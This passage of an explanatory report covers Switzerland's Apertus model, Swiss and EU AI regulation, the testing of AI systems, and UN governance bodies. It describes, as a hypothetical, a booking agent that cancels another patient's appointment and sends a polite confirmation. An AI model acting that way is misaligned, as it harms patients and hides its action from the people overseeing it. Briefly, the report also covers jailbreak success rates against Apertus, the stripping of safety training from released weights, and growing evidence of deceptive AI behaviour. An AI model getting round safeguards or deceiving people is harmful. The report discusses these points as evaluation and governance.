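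Imanol Schlag, the ETH researcher who co-leads Apertus, answered unfavourable comparisons in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) by saying that the project is "not about competing with frontier models" but about a trustworthy base on which organisations can build. In Swissinfo's *Apertus critics “misunderstand” Swiss AI model*, the Fribourg computer scientist Philippe Cudré-Mauroux likewise described Apertus as a generic model that others must adapt, not a Swiss ChatGPT.

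The canton of Ticino translates sensitive documents with Apertus, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested the model for answering citizens' questions but told Ibrahim that it had not yet used it in client projects. Apertus has been downloaded four million times, but downloads are a poor measure of use. The team's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments.

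A larger test began on 17 September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 as an option in Lumo, its privacy-focused AI assistant. Anchisi (2026) explains in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that chats stay encrypted, but users can choose to send anonymised feedback to the researchers. Commercial developers have long had such feedback from millions of people. The Apertus team will receive it only from volunteers, who may differ from other users, but that is still better than no feedback.

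Eamonn Maguire, Proton's director of AI, is somewhat less relaxed about competition than Schlag. He said that European AI "needs to be competitive so that people actually use it".

### The SATW article

*Compliant by design*, by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), makes the boldest claims for Apertus of any text that names Krause. It lists him under "Experts" but does not quote him, so its claims are not evidence of his opinions. It also does not mention that he advises the project, so a reader could easily mistake him for an independent expert.

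The Allen Institute published the first OLMo with its data and training code in early 2024, a year and a half before Apertus, which SATW calls "the world's first fully open large language model". The Apertus team also contradicts SATW in its own report, where Hernández-Cano and colleagues name the Allen Institute, EleutherAI, LLM360 and BigScience among the earlier exceptions to the practice of releasing only weights.

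The team makes a narrower claim, that Apertus was the first fully open model to combine 70 billion parameters with 15 trillion training tokens. The claim depends on both figures, because BigScience's BLOOM had 176 billion parameters in 2022 but was trained on far less text. Schlag made a still more modest claim in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus* (2025), placing the model "among the few fully open LLMs at this scale". Winkler counts it in a small group with OLMo and SmolLM, and Cudré-Mauroux calls it "one of the first" completely transparent models.

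SATW's legal claim is also stronger than the team's. It calls Apertus the only large language model that is "fully compatible" with the EU's AI Act and local data protection laws, but offers no comparison with every other model to support "only". Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they made their data choices with the aim of complying with the Act's data provisions, which are only part of the law. The launch announcement refers to "due consideration" of the Act's transparency obligations.

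The team has since become more cautious about claiming legal compliance. The Swiss AI Initiative's website for version 1.0 advertised a model "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements" under the heading "Compliant at Scale". The front page for version 1.5 uses the heading "Responsible at Scale" and no longer mentions the Act. Xu and colleagues publish documents prepared for the EU's rules but make "no claim about their legal sufficiency".

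SATW also writes that Apertus shows "transparent, superior AI is within reach", and uses "technological superiority" in a heading. Under that heading, the phrase refers to competition between countries, and SATW later admits that Apertus is far from the level of its better-funded competitors. The English may be a loose translation, so the word "superior" is weak evidence of what SATW meant, but a reader who stops at the introduction will overestimate the model's abilities.

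### Sovereignty on American chips

Apertus depends on foreign hardware. The American company HPE built Alps with chips from Nvidia, also American, and SATW remarks that Switzerland was lucky to buy them before the US government restricted their export. Other countries have the same problem. Dale (2025) points out in *Sovereign AI in 2025* that if Britain builds its own AI infrastructure, it will consist largely of Nvidia's chips.

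The defence is that depending on foreign chips is less serious than depending on a foreign online model. A foreign company can change or withdraw an online model overnight, while the chips in Lugano would continue to work after a dispute. This gives Switzerland time, but it still depends on foreign suppliers because the next generation of models will need new chips.

An open-weight model from abroad offers much of the same protection. Ticino's documents stay private because the canton runs the model itself, and it could run Qwen the same way. SATW worries that Europe plays only a secondary role in developing the technology, but concedes that local copies of foreign models are not the problem.

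The better argument for a Swiss model is therefore that Switzerland keeps the knowledge of how to build one. The ETH Board cites estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide can develop the largest models, and few students anywhere get to work on a modern one. Apertus does not have to beat its rivals to serve this purpose, but it must be good enough for the skills to transfer. Federico Magnolfi of the Ticino firm Artificialy told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it appeared.

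### Openness and safety

Publishing how a model was made does not make it safe. Xu and colleagues found that harmful requests, including ones that people had written to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded 29 per cent of the time with the large Apertus 1.5, but only 1.6 per cent of the time with a small Qwen model whose training data are secret. Apertus did, however, have the best score for bias in the comparison.

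Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is "capability limitations, rather than alignment", meaning that the model is not good enough to help much with serious harm. They also say that their tests show how often failures occur but not why. Openness helps researchers look for the reasons, because they can use the published intermediate versions of the model to work out when in training an unsafe behaviour appeared.

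Another objection is that nobody can recall released weights. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in an online model can switch the model off, but copies of Apertus will stay on other people's computers. Anyone can also train the safety behaviour out of a copy. The developers ask users to accept a policy before downloading, but this will not stop someone who intends to break it.

Their testing before release is a better answer. They removed the refusal behaviour from candidate versions and gave those versions to outside evaluators, to learn what the model could do if someone misused it. They also tested by hand whether the model would help with weapons or child abuse, and a bad result could block the release.

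Stronger open-weight models are already available, so withholding Apertus would deny a malicious user very little. But this argument, like the team's reliance on the model's limited capability, gets weaker as Apertus improves. Closing the gap with Gemma and Qwen would make Apertus more useful for hospitals and cantons, but would also make a mistaken release more serious.

In *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations recommends public purchasing from European open-weight developers alongside safety infrastructure and defences against powerful models that Europe does not control. It warns that open alternatives without such protection could undermine trust in openness.

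### Jaggi and Lawrence

Jaggi defends openness more directly than Krause does. In EPFL AI Center's *Switzerland and AI* (2025), he said that models "inherit all their strengths and weaknesses from the training data", and that the team therefore wanted to be explicit about it. "All" is an overstatement, because some weaknesses come from the training method. According to Xu and colleagues, the large Apertus 1.5 trails the small one on several image and audio tests partly because its training stopped early and its inherited settings left it less room to adapt. Such weaknesses strengthen the case for publishing the method along with the data.

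Jaggi was also more optimistic about resources. He took the Chinese model DeepSeek as a sign that a team can produce a high-quality model without a big multinational's resources. Apertus has so far only partly confirmed this, though judging by OLMo's scores, a non-profit institute seems able to get further.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who is not on the Apertus team, considers AI sovereignty from the user's perspective. ai@cam, his university's AI programme, argued in *UK needs clearer vision on AI sovereignty* (2025) that Britain should coordinate public purchasing, competition policy and international partnerships around a shared idea of public value. Lawrence said that Britain's universities, regulators and National Health Service could "prove AI systems work in the real world", and that the country might use these strengths strategically or squander them.

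Montgomery and Lawrence (2025) want universities to bring together the people who develop AI and the people who will use it or be affected by it. That role does not rule out a public model, and Lawrence shares the Swiss view that AI is becoming infrastructure. In *Interview Neil Lawrence*, from Germany's innovation agency SPRIND, he called AI "a radical change in society's information infrastructure".

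Lawrence's emphasis on showing that a system works in practice is in one respect closer to Krause's 2021 interview than the case for Apertus is. A health service that tests a system on its own patients learns whether the system is reliable there, whoever built it. But without the kind of access that the Apertus team provides, the service would still struggle to find out why the system failed, or to repair it without the developer's help.

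## Regulation, testing and international governance

Switzerland has no general law on AI and does not plan to write one. On 12 February 2025, its government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI affects them. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Switzerland will carry out the treaty by amending existing laws sector by sector, and will make general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection.

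*Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), a report by the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), describes three options the government had. It could keep changing individual laws as needed, ratify the convention, or ratify it and also introduce rules modelled on the EU's AI Act. OFCOM expected the third option to help Swiss companies sell AI products in the EU but also to bring heavy regulation. The Federal Council chose the second option.

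The law firm Homburger's guide, *Swiss AI Regulation*, explains that the convention prohibits no particular use of AI and leaves each country to assess whether it needs specific rules. The convention also applies mainly to public authorities. How far the new Swiss duties will reach private companies is therefore still uncertain, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide to the law in force.

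Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025 but, as of December 2026, does not have the legislation needed to ratify it. The government had planned to open a public consultation on a draft by the end of 2026, but in October OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave the date as spring 2027. The draft will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. After the consultation, the government must still send a bill to parliament, and opponents can demand a referendum, so binding rules are probably years away. For now, OFCOM has published a survey of each federal agency's activities and a guide to help companies write voluntary codes of conduct.

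In the meantime, older laws apply to some aspects of AI. The data protection act, for example, applies to training models. Chambers reports that the Swiss data protection commissioner examined how the platform X used personal data to train its chatbot Grok, and found this lawful because users could opt out. Under Swiss law, the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes even without negligence, but it is unsettled whether AI software sold on its own counts as a product.

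The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is one law for all sectors. It prohibits a few uses, places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. It came into force in August 2024 but will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The EU amended the law in 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and has applied since August 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they gave more time but changed little.

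### What Krause's views imply about the two laws

Krause does not appear to have commented publicly on the convention, the Swiss plans or the AI Act, so any link between his views and these measures is an inference.

Krause's rule that trust depends on the application seems at first to favour the Swiss approach. A medicines regulator knows what a diagnostic system has to do, and a financial regulator knows what can go wrong with a credit score. The 2025 overview starts from nearly the same idea, that AI's opportunities and risks are "heavily dependent on the context of use".

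But the AI Act also sorts most systems by what people use them for. It sets few requirements for a film recommender and many for a system that supports medical decisions, which is close to what Krause said in 2021 about reliability and stakes. His rule is compatible with both laws, which differ more in who sets and checks the requirements. He has not said who should do either.

The two laws differ more clearly on general-purpose models. The AI Act requires developers to document these models and publish a summary of the training data, while the outline of the Swiss draft mentions no separate rules for them. Krause said in 2025 that researchers can create transparency by disclosing their data. This is closer to the EU's approach, but he was describing what researchers can do, not what the law should require of companies.

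The business association digitalswitzerland and ETH brought 70 people to the ETH AI Center to discuss AI governance. The panel consisted of the ETH ethicist Effy Vayena, Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the AI Act, and representatives of Swisscom and Microsoft. In its summary, digitalswitzerland calls the Swiss approach "on the right track" and recommends regulating the use of technology, not the technology itself. The summary does not mention Krause, so the meeting is not evidence of his opinion.

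### Turning a requirement into a test

Both approaches need a way to check whether a system meets a requirement. The AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to be robust, but the word "robust" alone does not give an engineer a test to run.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. The hospital first decides what robustness means here, perhaps that spelling mistakes must not change the decision, and sets a minimum consistency of 98 per cent. It then collects 1,000 real messages, makes a misspelt copy of each and runs the system on both versions. If the system makes the same decision for 970 pairs, its consistency is 97 per cent and it fails the test.

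The test is reproducible, because another tester using the same messages, model version and settings should get about the same figure. It is still not a good test on its own, because a system that calls every message routine would score 100 per cent. The hospital also has to measure how often the decisions are right. Somebody still has to choose the 98 per cent, which is a judgement about patients' safety, not a technical result.

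Krause's demand for much more reliable methods in medicine and driving implies, among other things, very large tests, because the amount of evidence a tester needs rises steeply with the stakes. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, this chance drops to 5 per cent after about 3,000 trials, so a tester needs about that many trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that dangerous failures are rarer than one in 1,000. For one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000.

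The COMPL-AI framework does this kind of translation for the AI Act itself, turning the Act's requirements into measurable benchmarks for large language models (HumanXAI, 2026). ETH's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab developed it with the Sofia institute INSAIT and with LatticeFlow, the company Krause co-founded. Krause's colleague Martin Vechev, who also co-founded LatticeFlow, heads the lab. Good benchmark results do not amount to compliance, because the Act also has requirements that no benchmark measures, such as human oversight of the system in use.

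### The Davos sessions

In December 2023, LatticeFlow announced that it would become a primary provider of technical assessments to CertifAI, a testing and certification company owned by the accounting firm PwC and the inspection company DEKRA. Stricter rules on testing would probably bring LatticeFlow and CertifAI more customers.

A month later, LatticeFlow held the first of three annual sessions at AI House Davos, a venue that the ETH AI Center and the Berlin company Merantix run during the World Economic Forum. Krause thus had ties to both the host and the organiser. The 2024 session covered safety audits and standards, and LatticeFlow (2024) lists him as a participant for both ETH and the company. Other participants included the AI critic Gary Marcus, an official from the US standards institute NIST and Kai Zenner from the European Parliament. A summary on BrightTALK, a business webinar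 site, reports a consensus that standards and audits are essential, and emphasises third-party assessments. It describes the discussion as a whole, so it is unclear which of these points Krause made.

In 2025, Krause moderated a roundtable on how companies can comply with the AI Act. The co-host INSAIT announced that it would look for ways to turn the law's high-level principles into practical technical steps. LatticeFlow AI's *Bridging the Gap in the EU AI Act* quotes only one speaker, the Canadian deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who asked for "more transparency in AI risk management", including how companies evaluate and reduce risks.

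Krause moderated again in January 2026, in a 50-minute session with Bengio and nine others on the programme. The phrase "trust by evidence" comes from the organiser's announcement. LatticeFlow AI explains it as reproducible evaluations, records that an auditor can check, and assurance methods that help companies adopt AI. It argues that general principles do not scale without such evidence. The company has a commercial reason to say this, but the hospital example supports part of the claim, since nobody can test a system against a principle until someone has defined a measurement.

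The agenda also distinguished testing a model from testing the whole system, and testing outputs from testing behaviour. The second distinction matters for AI agents, which act on their own. An agent that books hospital appointments might write a polite confirmation after cancelling another patient's slot to make room. A test of the message alone would miss the cancellation.

The same year, Krause was a panellist at another AI House session, alongside people from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the standards body ISO and the AI Alliance, an industry group. RegHorizon (2026), the consultancy whose managing partner moderated, says that the panel explored certification schemes, audit methods and technical benchmarks. The moderator's optimistic summary of the four panellists' remarks was that "long-standing silos are beginning to dissolve".

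None of these published accounts quotes Krause. They show that he has given time to the subject of testing for three years running, which fits his earlier demand for reliability, but not which tests, if any, he would make compulsory. Moderating a panel does not show that he agrees with its speakers, and he and Bengio had taken opposite sides on the pause letter.

Ilic was clearer in the joint 2023 interview, saying that testing and certification matter but should not displace open research. A good reason, which he did not give, is that a certificate covers only the faults people already know how to test for. Inspectors can add a check for misspelt messages once researchers have found that spelling mistakes cause a model to make errors. A university laboratory, for example, helped to develop the COMPL-AI benchmarks. Ilic's view leaves a practical problem, because a public research team may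 not have the money for audits.

### The UN advisory body

Testers in different countries also need shared definitions. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, on which Krause served from October 2023, found that standards bodies had no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". It counted 117 published AI standards by mid-2024, up from three in 2018.

The body had 39 members, who took part as individuals, not for their employers. ELLIS expected Krause and Petri Myllymäki of the University of Helsinki to help build a scientific consensus on AI's risks and opportunities. A Davos programme published by Swisscom lists Krause at a January 2024 breakfast on the body's work, with the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, and fellow member Marietje Schaake. Krause does not appear to have said publicly what he argued for in the body's meetings.

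In its final report of September 2024, the United Nations body made seven recommendations:

- an independent scientific panel that would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, risks and uncertainties;
- a policy dialogue between governments and other interested groups, twice a year;
- an exchange for AI standards, with a register of definitions and of ways to measure AI systems;
- a network of centres that would train officials and give researchers access to computing power and data;
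- a global fund to help countries that cannot afford these things;
- a global framework for the data used to train AI;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

These are mostly ways to share knowledge and resources. The body discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one. It wrote that stronger functions, such as monitoring, verification and enforcement, might become necessary if the risks grew more acute.

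The report cannot be taken as Krause's own view, because no member had to endorse every point. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Krause together with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The report states that no one understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs. Tallinn would probably put more weight on that statement than Krause would, but the report does not show how either of them interpreted it.

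### A network for computing power

The recommendations on computing power resemble a project that Switzerland had started eight months earlier. On 17 January 2024, the Swiss foreign ministry launched an international computation and AI network at AI House Davos. According to the event notice from Cyber Valley, a German AI research cluster, the network aims to balance AI development globally by focusing on computing, data and research that serve the UN's development goals.

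The notice lists Krause as a speaker for the ETH AI Center. The others were State Secretary Alexandre Fasel, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Ciira Maina of Data Science Africa and Thomas Schulthess, who directs the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The five speakers shared twenty minutes, so each could speak only briefly, and the notice contains no quotations.

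The UN body documented the problem they wanted to address, reporting that developing countries hosted none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large AI models. A researcher in Nairobi who wants to train a crop-disease model on local photographs may have the data and the skills but no machine to run it on. Sharing time on a supercomputer like Alps would help, but the researcher would depend on Switzerland's willingness to share. The network and the UN proposals are similar, but there is no evidence that Krause carried the idea from one to the other.

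### Geneva in 2026 and 2027

Two of the seven recommendations had become working institutions by the summer of 2026. The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July. Governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which cannot make binding rules.

The panel's two co-chairs emphasised different dangers in an interview with Kawamori for *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, talked about lies that spread fast online and called information integrity "the core of the battle". Bengio said that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems is growing, and that science cannot guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or through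 malicious use. In 2023, Krause treated misinformation as a serious risk and a machine takeover as science fiction. The UN has now put a leading advocate of each concern at the head of the same panel. The co-chairs were giving their own views, and the other 38 members may not all agree with them.

The Swiss government wants international rules to stay light. The day after the dialogue ended, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, said international governance of AI is a good thing if it is "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026).

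Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026) reports that politicians from every parliamentary group have asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the next global AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027. In November, the government rejected a motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, although it said it shared part of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Krause does not appear to have taken a public position in this dispute.

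### Krüger and Dignum

Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), has said more about the AI Act than Krause has. He told Corinna Visser of the German news service Table.Media that the law could make Europe a global pioneer, but that it must not stifle innovation and still had room for improvement. Krüger wants investment in safety technology as well as regulation. The two go together, because legislators can require a learning drone to stay within safe limits, but engineers need methods like Krause's safe exploration to comply. Krause raised the same worry about innovation in 2023, when he argued against a pause. He has not said whether the AI Act strikes the right balance.

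Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, supports binding rules more firmly and argues that regulation can encourage responsible innovation. Dignum served with Krause on the UN body and had earlier belonged to the EU's expert group on AI. That group published voluntary guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, and the AI Act later made several of their principles, including human oversight and robustness, compulsory for high-risk systems.

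If the tests were voluntary, the hospital that sorts its patients' messages could decide that 97 per cent was good enough and use the system despite its fault, while a competitor that spent another year fixing the fault would lose time and money. A binding rule would prevent both from using the system until it passed. But a badly chosen test would do more damage if it were compulsory, because it may keep a useful system from patients or give a dangerous one an official certificate. The UN body complained in its report that compliance "often rests on voluntarism", but Krause has not said in his own name what should happen to a system that fails its test.
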